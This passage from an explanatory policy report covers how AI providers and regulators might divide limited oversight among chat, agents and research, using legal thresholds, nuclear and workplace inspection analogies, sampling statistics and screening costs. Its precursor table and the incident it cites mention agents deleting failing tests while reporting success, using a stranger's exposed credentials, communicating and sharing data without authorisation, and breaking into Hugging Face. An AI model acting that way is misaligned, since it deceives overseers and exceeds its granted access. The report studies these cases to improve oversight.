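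At a rate of 1.9%, a million sessions would include 19,000 severe cases of weakened oversight, more than the hypothetical provider's reviewers could read. The provider should instead group the cases by cause and examine a few from each group closely. If agents often merge code without approval because of one faulty permission setting, fixing that setting would address all the cases in that group.

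| Small failure | What it shares with a disaster | What still stands in the way | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat model gives a wrong cooking time | Usually nothing | Not applicable | No |
| A coding agent deletes a failing test and reports success | A tendency to make work look successful | Code review and limited permissions | Yes, if the agent could also get around the review |
| An agent disguises a forbidden action and a final check stops it | The attempt itself | One check | Yes, and it needs immediate attention |
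| An agent in a test uses a stranger's credentials to search for a file | Willingness to use access it was not given | Little beyond the agent's choice of what to do next | Yes |

According to OpenAI, the last example happened on 13 May, when an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file it needed for a training task. This was two months before the July attack, which involved the same kind of motive and access and targeted the same company.

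This classification is much easier after a disaster than before one. People can imagine a series of events leading from almost any small failure to a catastrophe, so a provider should ask for a specific chain of events and check how well each remaining safeguard works. Failures with no such chain give no warning of rare disasters, but they may still deserve attention for the harm they cause directly, as with bad answers to people in distress.

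A change in the mix of failures can matter more than a change in their number. OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident and measured how often agents communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Someone tracking only the total would have missed that the model was learning the behaviour that later made the attack possible.

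## Do laws go by reach or by severity?

Lawmakers also have to decide where to focus oversight, and they usually set thresholds above which a company or model faces extra duties. The main thresholds for AI and online services are based on the number of users, the computation used to train a model, or the harm the model could do.

| Law | What brings extra duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million users a month in the EU | Now, once the European Commission designates the service |
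| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Follows California | From January 2027 |

These thresholds determine which companies and models the authorities look at, but a provider can still decide how to divide its reviewers' hours among chat, agents and research.

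### Counting users

The Digital Services Act covers online services such as social networks and marketplaces. It puts its heaviest duties, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits, on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more, so the threshold remains tied to a share of the public. The reasoning is that a fault in a service that reaches so many people is a problem for society.

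Users are also fairly easy to count. But according to the European Commission's *DSA* page, the platforms report the numbers themselves and update them at least every six months.

The Act counts people, so it follows reach, which is not quite the same as volume. Its user threshold would not cover the invented research service. Even if a different European made each of the service's 100,000 yearly runs, all in the same month, it would have only 0.2% of the users needed. Chat might fall short too. Its billion runs a year come to about 83 million a month, or 8 million people at ten runs each.

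### Counting computation

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model has that status if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold (EY, 2025).

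According to a recital to the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Training computation is only a rough predictor, but a developer can calculate it before anybody has used the model, so a dangerous model with ten customers can meet the threshold as easily as a popular one.

However, computation doesn't measure what a model can do. Developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more of them over time. The invented research service might also run on a narrow model trained only on biological data. Such a model could be dangerous and still fall outside both the AI Act and SB 53, which cover models designed for a wide range of tasks.

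Reach does count under the second route. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the number of registered end users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users there have access. Even when a model meets that criterion, the European Commission still has to make a decision. It can also consider what a model is able to do by itself, and says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

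That second consideration matters for the company agents. With 1,000 corporate customers, they would have a tenth of the business users needed for the presumption, even though one shared flaw could cost those customers $500 million. Someone at the Commission would therefore have to notice what the agents can do. The Act's duties also apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, so a model that its developer uses only internally may escape them.

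### Counting deaths and dollars

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law covers companies based on their training computation and revenue, not on harm, and requires them to look for the kinds of harm it defines as catastrophic.

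AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

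Of the three invented uses, only research could qualify, with its $10 billion loss. The agents' $500 million loss is too small, although their expected loss is the same as research's. Even a bigger loss might not count if the agents made a mistake, because carelessness with a database is neither a cyberattack nor theft. The words "single incident" exclude harms that add up one person at a time, such as bad answers to people in distress. The definition also sets no minimum probability, unlike the 1-in-200-year standard for European insurers, so each company has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it is "material".

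The legislature chose the computation threshold partly to spare small companies. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, supporters said it covered only well-resourced frontier companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. In the final law, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need more legislation.

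SB 53 requires more than the user-based rules do for models that a developer keeps to itself. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. But these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post about a federal draft with a similar revenue threshold, points to Safe Superintelligence, a company with more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue. Such a company could train a frontier model and use it only internally without having to send California regular reports on what the model might do.

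The law is also weak on near misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The most plausible ground for reporting the break-in would be that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether that had happened. By contrast, the nuclear regulator scored the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse even though it had injured nobody.

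New York's original RAISE Act combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, including its approach to catastrophic risk. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, so New York could still end up requiring more than California does.

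### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals as of 4 December 2026. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is only a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Main control |
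|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |

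All three focus oversight on severity, but they differ most in when that oversight would happen. A release licence, as in the MONITOR Act, concentrates effort just before the public gets a model, which would have been too late for the Hugging Face incident. The SAFE AI Act would cover models before their own developers start using them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

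Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations put a developer in the lowest tier. The middle tier required revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, and the highest raised those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Only companies in the highest tier would have had to hire an independent verifier for continuing assessment. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company may be building, but because the bill required both, a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell would have stayed in the lowest tier.

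The July version defined harm much as California does, but according to the summary it counted loss of control as an incident without requiring an injury. Under its standard, verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A popular model has more benefits, so it could pass with a larger risk of disaster than a model that few people use.

### How a nuclear regulator assigns its inspectors

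The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more developed answer, because it has to divide inspectors' hours among plants that are all dangerous. Its Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000, begins with baseline inspections at every plant, however good the plant's record. Resident inspectors work at the site all year, and specialists visit to examine subjects such as fire protection. Inspectors can't look at everything, so they sample the equipment that matters most for safety. They also check figures that the plant reports, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns.

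When inspectors find a fault that could contribute to an accident, the commission estimates how much it added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and gives it a colour. (Faults in areas such as emergency planning have their own scales.)

| Colour | Added chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
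| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a faulty pump raises the chance of core damage by 2 in 100,000 a year for as long as the fault lasts. If the plant fixes the pump after three months, the fault has added a quarter of that, or 1 in 200,000, and is rated white. If the fault lasts the whole year, it is rated yellow.

A plant with only green findings gets only the baseline inspections. A white finding brings an extra inspection of that problem and its causes, a yellow one brings a broader inspection, and a red one can bring a team to examine how the whole plant manages safety. In 2011 the commission gave the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama a red finding because a valve in an emergency cooling system had failed, even though there had been no accident and the plant's customers would not have noticed anything.

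The process covers every plant and inspects more deeply where the risk is higher. The baseline inspections are meant to find faults at plants that nobody was worried about, which a pure tail rule would not do. An AI regulator could copy this structure by inspecting every frontier developer to some extent and inspecting more wherever it finds a serious weakness. It could not copy the colours, because AI has no failure records long enough to support them. A coarser scale might work, such as the number of safeguards left when the inspectors found the problem.

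### Who checks the developer's judgement?

The best objection to severity triggers is that they rely on the judgement of the company they are meant to constrain. Under SB 53, a developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its own models against them and reports a summary. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that is honestly optimistic about its models faces little legal risk. A user count leaves less room for optimism, and outsiders can compare it with other traffic measurements.

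Lawmakers have dealt with part of this objection by using computation and revenue to decide who is covered. Both can be counted, although outsiders usually know less about a training run than about a website's popularity. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify these definitions when it recommends changes to them. Companies still have to judge how dangerous their models are, and more accurate user counts would not help, since the number of users has almost nothing to do with a model's danger.

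In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, urged Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory and to have outsiders examine models before both internal and external deployment. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act in December, had already called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions in his piece *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

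State law has been slower to require outside audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law only requires developers to explain how they use third parties. Of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

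An evaluator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for federal testing before release would be effective only to the extent that the testing agency had the capacity to carry it out. But it counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that at this scale the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry. The staffing seems manageable. If five laboratories each had eight models a year to examine, at 500 hours per model, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. Ten times that many would be about the number of resident inspectors that the nuclear commission has kept at its plants, though finding that many people with the right skills would be harder than paying them.

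Independence may be the more serious problem. The July FRONTIER Act would have let each very large developer hire its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Evidently because of this risk, the bill called for a yearly government report on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. Nuclear plants also pay for their oversight, through fees, but they don't choose their inspectors, and the commission has its own risk models to compare with the plant's.

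Evaluators with good access can establish whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, or whether monitoring runs where a company says it does. They can't measure the chance of a disaster per run, but a regulator doesn't need that figure to decide where to send inspectors. If evaluators find that one model can carry out a cyberattack unaided and another can't, the first should get more of the inspectors' time, even if the second has a hundred times as many users.

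## How should a fixed budget be divided?

Inspectors and reviewers can measure how much harm each kind of use causes, or they can prevent harm by catching a dangerous run before it does damage. One review can do a little of both, but the best way to divide reviews for measuring harm differs from the best way to divide them for preventing it.

### Measuring harm

To estimate a total from a sample, statisticians take more items from a group if it is large, if its items vary a lot, or if they are cheap to check. Neyman's rule, named after a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the sample from each group proportional to

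number of items × standard deviation ÷ √(cost per item).

If all the items in a group were identical, checking one would be enough, however large the group. The number of items to check in a group is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per item, because each extra item reduces the error by less than the one before. If reviews of research cost four times as much as other reviews, the provider should do half as many of them, relative to the rest, as it would if costs were equal. Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* traces the idea back to 1883.

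Suppose the invented provider can afford one million reviews a year, at equal cost. If people spent five minutes on each run, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours, so a model would have to do most of them. For a rare loss, the standard deviation per run is roughly the size of the loss times the square root of its probability. For research, that is $10 billion × √(1 in 100 million), or $1 million.

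| Kind of use | Runs a year | Standard deviation per run | Reviews, volume rule | Reviews, Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 1 billion | $0.32 | 990,000 | 1,300 |
| Company agents | 10 million | $22,000 | 9,900 | 898,700 |
| Specialist research | 100,000 | $1 million | 100 | 100,000 |

Neyman's rule would at first assign about 309,000 reviews to research, three times the number of research runs. When a group is assigned more reviews than it has runs, the sampler reviews every run in that group and applies the rule again to the remaining groups.

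Under the volume rule, the estimate of the year's losses would have a standard error of about $10 billion. Neyman's rule cuts this to about $225 million, which is still too large to be useful because it is more than ten times the $21 million expected loss the provider is trying to measure.

Even the Neyman sample has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a run that triggers an agent failure or a research disaster, compared with about 1 in 48,000 for the volume rule. In almost every year, reviewers would check a million runs, find no catastrophe and estimate the risk at zero. They would also learn less about chat than under the volume rule, because 1,300 exchanges would probably include none of chat's 10,000 yearly harms, while the volume rule's 990,000 would include about ten. Random review is therefore not enough, and the provider also has to use other methods, such as sampling from an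 altered model that fails more often, planting attacks, or counting the attempts that its safeguards stop.

Volume is a much better guide when groups vary by similar amounts. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated an auditor who could check only 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence. Checking the same number from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimate of the model's accuracy. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size lowered the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman's rule, with the standard deviations known in advance, lowered it only slightly more, to 2.41. Answers are either right or wrong, so a group's standard deviation is at most 0.5, and it is still 0.3 when 90% of the answers are right. In the three-use example, by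 contrast, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about three million.

When a model does the reviewing, people still have to check how often it is wrong. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. This would have required fewer human checks than a simple random audit in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even under favourable assumptions, and in none on a second set of questions, which included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken about four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

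The standard deviations are also unknown before the reviews begin. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, propose learning them during the reviews. Their method gives each new human check to the task where it could plausibly reduce the error most per dollar, so tasks about which little is known get some checks too. On a real survey of 68 questions, with answers predicted by a model, the method was as accurate as an equal division with up to 4.5% fewer human checks. In an artificial test with larger differences between tasks, it needed up to 22.7% fewer.

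This works for surveys because a modest number of answers shows how much answers vary. A million reviews of the invented provider's runs would usually show no variation in losses for the agents or the research service. A provider that relied on observed variation would move its reviews to chat, the only use where it had seen any harm. To avoid this, it would have to take the standard deviations for the other two uses from a catastrophe model or expert judgement, and accept the errors in those estimates.

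A provider that doesn't know how long its reviews will take can use Kadane's variation, which was designed for an audit of a government database. The planners could guess fairly easily which records would cost more to check than others, but their estimate of the total cost could have been wrong by a factor of five. Kadane therefore had auditors work down a ranked list. They check one item from each group, then keep adding whichever item reduces the error most per dollar until the money runs out. The sample is then the best available for the amount spent, as long as the auditors don't decide when to stop based on what they have found.

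### Stopping harm

A provider that wants to prevent harm can rank its checks in much the same way, by how much expected loss each one prevents per dollar. If the last dollar spent on research prevents $3 of expected loss and the last dollar spent on agents prevents $8, moving a dollar from research to agents prevents about $5 more. The provider should keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each funded check prevents the same expected loss, and spend nothing on checks whose first dollar would prevent less.

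Suppose a deep review costs $1 per run and stops half the harm. It prevents $0.0005 of expected loss on a chat exchange, $0.50 on an agent run and $50 on a research run, so only research runs are worth reviewing this way. A screen that also stops half the harm but costs $0.0001 per run is worth using on everything, because even on chat it prevents five times its cost in expected loss.

The provider can also use both checks. If a deep review stops half of the harm that gets past the screen, the ranking is:

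| Check, applied to every run | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen research | $10 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Screen agents | $1,000 | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Deep review of research | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $25 |
| Screen chat | $100,000 | $500,000 | $5 |
| Deep review of agents | $10 million | $2.5 million | $0.25 |
| Deep review of chat | $1 billion | $250,000 | $0.00025 |

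For $201,010, the provider could buy everything in the first four rows and prevent $13 million of its $21 million expected loss. Chat and research would each get about half of the money and the agents only 0.5%, although the agents account for nearly half of the expected loss. The volume rule, the tail rule and a division by expected loss would all split the money differently, because they leave out what a check costs and how well it works.

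The table also omits false alarms, which matter most for chat. The provider gains only $0.0004 per exchange after paying for the screen. If each wrongful refusal costs a user $1, the screen does more harm than good once it wrongly refuses more than 0.04% of exchanges. That standard is hard to meet, since Anthropic's latest weapons classifier refuses 0.05% of live traffic. By the same calculation, a screen on agent runs would still be worthwhile if it wrongly refused almost half of the traffic, but customers wouldn't accept that many refusals.

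The screen could send flagged runs to a reviewer instead of blocking them. Suppose it flags 0.05% of agent runs, and these include half of the dangerous ones. The average stake on a flagged run is then $1,000, so a $1 review that stops half of the harm prevents $500. Deep review is therefore well worth its cost on these 5,000 runs, although it would cost more than it prevented if applied to all agent runs. Flagged chat exchanges would have an average stake of only $1, so reviewing one would still cost twice as much as it prevented. If chat also caused one death a year, valued at $10 million, the average stake on a flagged exchange would rise to $11 and the review would be worthwhile.

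Giving extra weight to very large losses could plausibly change the decision only for the agents. A deep review of research already prevents losses worth 50 times its cost, and a review of chat would need a weight of 2,000 to be worthwhile. A $1 review of an agent run prevents $0.50 in losses, so it becomes worthwhile once the overseer counts each dollar lost in an agent disaster as more than two dollars. If the screen has already halved the stake, the weight has to exceed four. An overseer might accept a weight above two if so many companies failed at once that nobody was free to repair their systems. The catastrophe-bond prices discussed earlier imply a weight of about four for the agents, but part of that reflects investors' fear of ruin.

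Workplace inspections provide some evidence on targeting. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel measure the effect of inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Their article *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that the agency tends to choose workplaces with bad past records. Better targeting could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over a decade without a larger inspection budget.

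Johnson and colleagues found that inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from better forecasts of where injuries would occur, and little came from knowing which employers would respond to an inspection. This suggests that an AI provider could benefit from directing its reviews to the highest estimated risks, even if it can't estimate the reviews' effect. However, OSHA could base its forecasts on records of many thousands of injuries, and nobody has similar records for AI disasters.

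### How insurers assign capital

Insurers hold capital to survive bad years, and the investors who provide it expect a return, so an insurer has to decide how much of that return each line of business should earn. A common method divides the capital by each line's contribution to the tail average, which is the average loss in, say, the worst 0.5% of years. A line that causes 30% of the losses in those years is assigned 30% of the capital, and its prices have to cover 30% of the return.

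This method assigns 83% of the invented provider's capital to research, 17% to the agents and 0.04% to chat. Dividing the $201,010 for oversight in the same way would give research about $167,000, although all the checks available for it cost only $100,010. The agents would get about $33,500, most of which would go to deep reviews that cost more than the losses they prevent. Chat would get $84, enough to screen fewer than one exchange in 1,000, even though each dollar spent on screening it prevents $5 of loss.

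Dividing a budget by tail share works better for capital than for oversight. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss whichever business line caused it, but a dollar of oversight can prevent thousands of dollars of loss or almost none, depending on where it is spent. The tail share shows which uses create the danger, which helps in deciding who should pay for oversight, but a provider shouldn't use it to decide where to spend the money.

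Some insurers divide capital differently, partly because this method ignores a loss just below the cut-off. Another method divides the capital layer by layer. Every loss uses the first dollar, so all lines share its cost, but only the largest losses use the last dollar. If the provider held $501 million, equal to its 200-year loss, this layered method would assign about 95% to the agents and 5% to research, because an agent failure is 20 times as likely to use the money.

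### Hostile users move

The calculations so far assume that the risk stays where it is when the provider reassigns its reviewers. That is reasonable for accidents, but people who misuse AI on purpose can go wherever they are least likely to be caught.

Suppose hostile users cause all of the research service's expected loss, and the chat model could give them the same dangerous answers. The screen and the deep reviews cut the expected loss from research from $10 million to $2.5 million. If nobody watches chat, hostile users can ask their questions there instead. The expected loss then returns to $10 million, and the $100,010 spent on overseeing research achieves nothing. Screening chat would cut this loss to $5 million and prevent $500,000 of ordinary harm. A false-alarm rate of about 0.5% on chat would then be worth accepting, compared with 0.04% before.

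Bier (2005) used game theory to study this problem for terrorism in *Choosing What to Protect*. A defender divides resources among several targets. The attacker sees the defences and chooses the target with the highest expected payoff, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each one. Strengthening one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so extra defence can do harm if it diverts attackers to a more valuable target. Bier also found that one central defender does better than a separate defender for each target, because separate defenders have no reason to care about the attacks they divert to other targets.

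In the model, when the budget is tight and targets differ greatly in value, the best choice can be to leave the least valuable ones undefended, even if an attack there would certainly succeed. Bier criticises the US Congress for distributing about 40% of anti-terrorism grant money as guaranteed minimum shares for every state, regardless of need. Whether any target should be left undefended depends on the model's assumptions. Hausken, in *Choosing what to protect*, describes a model by Nikoofal and Zhuang in which the defender knows only a range for the attacker's valuation of each target, and the best plan defends every target.

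Bier's exception applies to targets where a successful attack does little damage. Chat's low average stake, a tenth of a cent, doesn't make it such a target, because that average comes from ordinary users. An attacker who gets weapon instructions from a chat service can do as much harm as one who gets them from a research service. A provider could more safely leave a service unwatched if its model were too weak to help with anything catastrophic. If two services run on equally capable models, neither should have zero coverage.

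Minimum coverage of chat, screening a random 1% of exchanges, would cost only $1,000 a year. If the screen recognised half of the dangerous exchanges it checked, an attacker who needed 100 exchanges would have a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm, compared with 0.5% for an attacker who needed only one. Such light coverage therefore works much better against long projects than against quick questions.

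There is limited evidence that hostile users move in response to monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases in which people misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, the company's most capable kinds. Attackers may have avoided the models with the strictest safeguards, but they may also have found the older models cheaper or easier to get, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse of the newer ones.

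There is clearer evidence that attackers can use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operations that appeared to do so, including one, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A 2026 edition adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider that monitors all of its own services may therefore push some attackers towards its competitors, and it will count the harm they do there as harm its monitoring prevented. That is a reason for companies to share what they learn about attackers, and for a regulator to look at coverage across the industry.

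### What severity-first handling neglects

Overseers who cannot deal with every reported problem also have to choose which reports to handle. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisor that could handle only about half of its incoming work. Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Experts' reports took the most work and tended to describe the most damaging problems, and a few reports in each group described problems far worse than the rest.

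The researchers compared four policies, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months. The supervisor handled reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority with a bonus for covering different types of risk. The priority score combined a problem's potential damage with how easily people could encounter or exploit it.

| Policy | Mean potential damage per report handled | Mean work per report | Damage per unit of work |
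|---|---|---|---|
| Priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Handling the highest-priority reports first addressed more than twice as much potential damage per unit of work as handling them in order of arrival. This is unsurprising because the policy selected for damage and the simulation included some very damaging reports. Choosing a more varied set of reports lowered the potential damage addressed per report by 18%, but those reports also took less work, so the damage addressed per unit of work fell by only about 5%. If real reports resembled the simulated ones, a supervisor could cover a wider range of problems with little loss in the damage addressed per unit of work.

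Cebrian and colleagues also used a logarithm in the priority score to keep extreme cases from dominating, which made the policy milder than it sounds. A problem of medium accessibility scores only about twice as high when its damage is 10,000 as when it is 100. A supervisor who ranked reports by expected loss would concentrate much more on the worst ones and probably neglect more of the rest.

To study that neglect, the researchers added feedback to the simulation. Sources became more willing to report when the supervisor handled their reports, and less willing when it ignored them. Each type of risk became rarer when the supervisor dealt with it and more common again when it didn't. Over time, experts reported more, while ordinary users and public testers reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back. Only ordinary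 users reported those two types of problem in the simulation, so as they reported less, the supervisor lost its only source of information about them.

The equations make some such effect likely, and the researchers chose the values in them without data from a real supervisor, so the simulation cannot show how strong the effect would be. But it suggests that ranking by loss prevented per dollar leaves out a drawback of ignoring minor reports. Handling a minor report fixes the problem and also encourages the person who sent it to report the next one, which may be serious.

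Cebrian and colleagues also applied the priority and order-of-arrival policies to about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contained toxic content. The priority policy again dealt with the highest-scoring cases sooner. However, the scores for potential damage came from software that detects insults, threats and obscenity, so a rude joke could outrank a polite request for help with a weapon. The test therefore shows that the sorting works on real data, but not that it would prevent more harm.

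### Costly safeguards for a few tasks

The ranking by loss prevented per dollar suggests that a provider should use its most expensive checks on a small part of its traffic. A June 2026 forum post, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that using expensive safeguards on under 1% of tasks could bring much or most of the available safety benefit. Safeguards that make a task 100 times as expensive raise a company's total costs by about 10% if it uses them only on the riskiest 0.1% of actions. The post therefore disputes the common objection that competitors without expensive safety measures would charge less and win the customers, because that objection assumes a company pays the extra cost on every task.

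The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the percentage. Applied to 1% of actions, the same safeguards would almost double total costs. The arithmetic also holds only if all actions cost about the same to begin with. In the invented example, the agents make up 1% of runs. If an agent run used 100 times as much computing power as a chat exchange, the agents would account for half of the provider's costs, and making them 100 times as expensive would multiply the total bill by about 50. The research service is a much better candidate because it makes up only 0.01% of runs.

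The main difficulty is knowing in advance which tasks are dangerous. When a reader asked, "Top n% of what?", the reply was that a production database needs more care than an ordinary one, and a database for nuclear weapons needs more still. Such cases are easy to recognise. The post also suggests that if providers charged 100 times as much for a more reliable agent, customers would choose it for their most important work. That might work where the customer would bear the loss, but not where strangers would. Someone planning an attack would also choose the cheaper agent.

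A provider doesn't have to be very good at picking agent runs for a deep review to pay for itself. Suppose it selects 1% of runs for the $1 review. If it chose them at random, these 100,000 runs would have an average stake of $1. The review pays for itself once the stake exceeds $2, so the provider has to choose only twice as well as chance. But getting most of the safety benefit is much harder. If the selected runs carried 5% of the agents' expected loss, the reviews would cost $100,000 and prevent $250,000 in losses, but the other 95% would remain in runs that got no deep review, and the chance of a disaster would be almost the same.

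The post describes it as possible but unlikely that risk is too widely spread for this approach to work. One of the first signs of the Hugging Face break-in came from a spreadsheet task that few people would have put in the riskiest 1%, which lends some support to the worry.

The post's other proposal relies less on prediction. Companies give only a few trusted employees direct access to their bank accounts, and everyone else has to send a request. A provider could similarly let only a few closely monitored agents delete customers' data or change security settings. It would then know where those actions should happen. But the agents at OpenAI used credentials that nobody had given them, so the provider would still need a cheap screen on all its other agents to catch attempts to get the same access.

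## What if the chance of the worst case is unknown?

To follow the tail rule, a provider needs probabilities for disasters, which it has no good way to check. It would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that its research service causes fewer than one every 1,000 years. If one analyst expected a disaster every 1,000 years and another expected one every 100,000, decades without a disaster would barely help show who was right. Under the tail rule, research's share of the oversight budget depends largely on which estimate the provider uses.

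By contrast, chat causes 10,000 harms a year, enough for a provider to measure the rate to within a few per cent if people report them. A defender of the volume rule can therefore object that the tail rule gives the budget to whoever makes the most alarming guess.

### When past losses mislead

The size of a disaster can be as hard to estimate as its probability. Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m,

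chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^a,

where a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million and the exponent is 2, one loss in 10,000 exceeds $100 million. If the exponent is 1.1, about one in 158 does.

For exponents above 1, the average loss is m × a ÷ (a − 1), and the worst fraction q of losses makes up q^(1 − 1/a) of the total.

| Tail exponent | Average loss, if the smallest is $1 million | Share of total from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 0.01% |
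|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | $2 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 22% | 5% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 66% | 43% |

With an exponent of 1.1, a record of 100 losses would typically average about $5 million, less than half the true average. The worst 0.01% of losses account for 43% of the total, and a record of 100 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Even 10,000 losses would typically average only about $7 million.

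An analyst could estimate the exponent instead, but an estimate from 100 losses would have a margin of error of about 0.2. The true exponent could then be 1.3, which makes the average loss about $4 million, or 0.9, which makes it infinite.

The average becomes infinite once the exponent falls to 1. Losses ten times as large are then ten times as rare, so every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average, and the sum never stops growing. Real losses cannot exceed everything people have, so the real average is finite, but it depends heavily on that limit. With an exponent of 0.8 and a limit of $1 trillion per loss, the average is about $75 million. Raising the limit to $100 trillion raises the average to about $195 million, although hardly any records would contain a loss near either limit.

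### The dismal theorem

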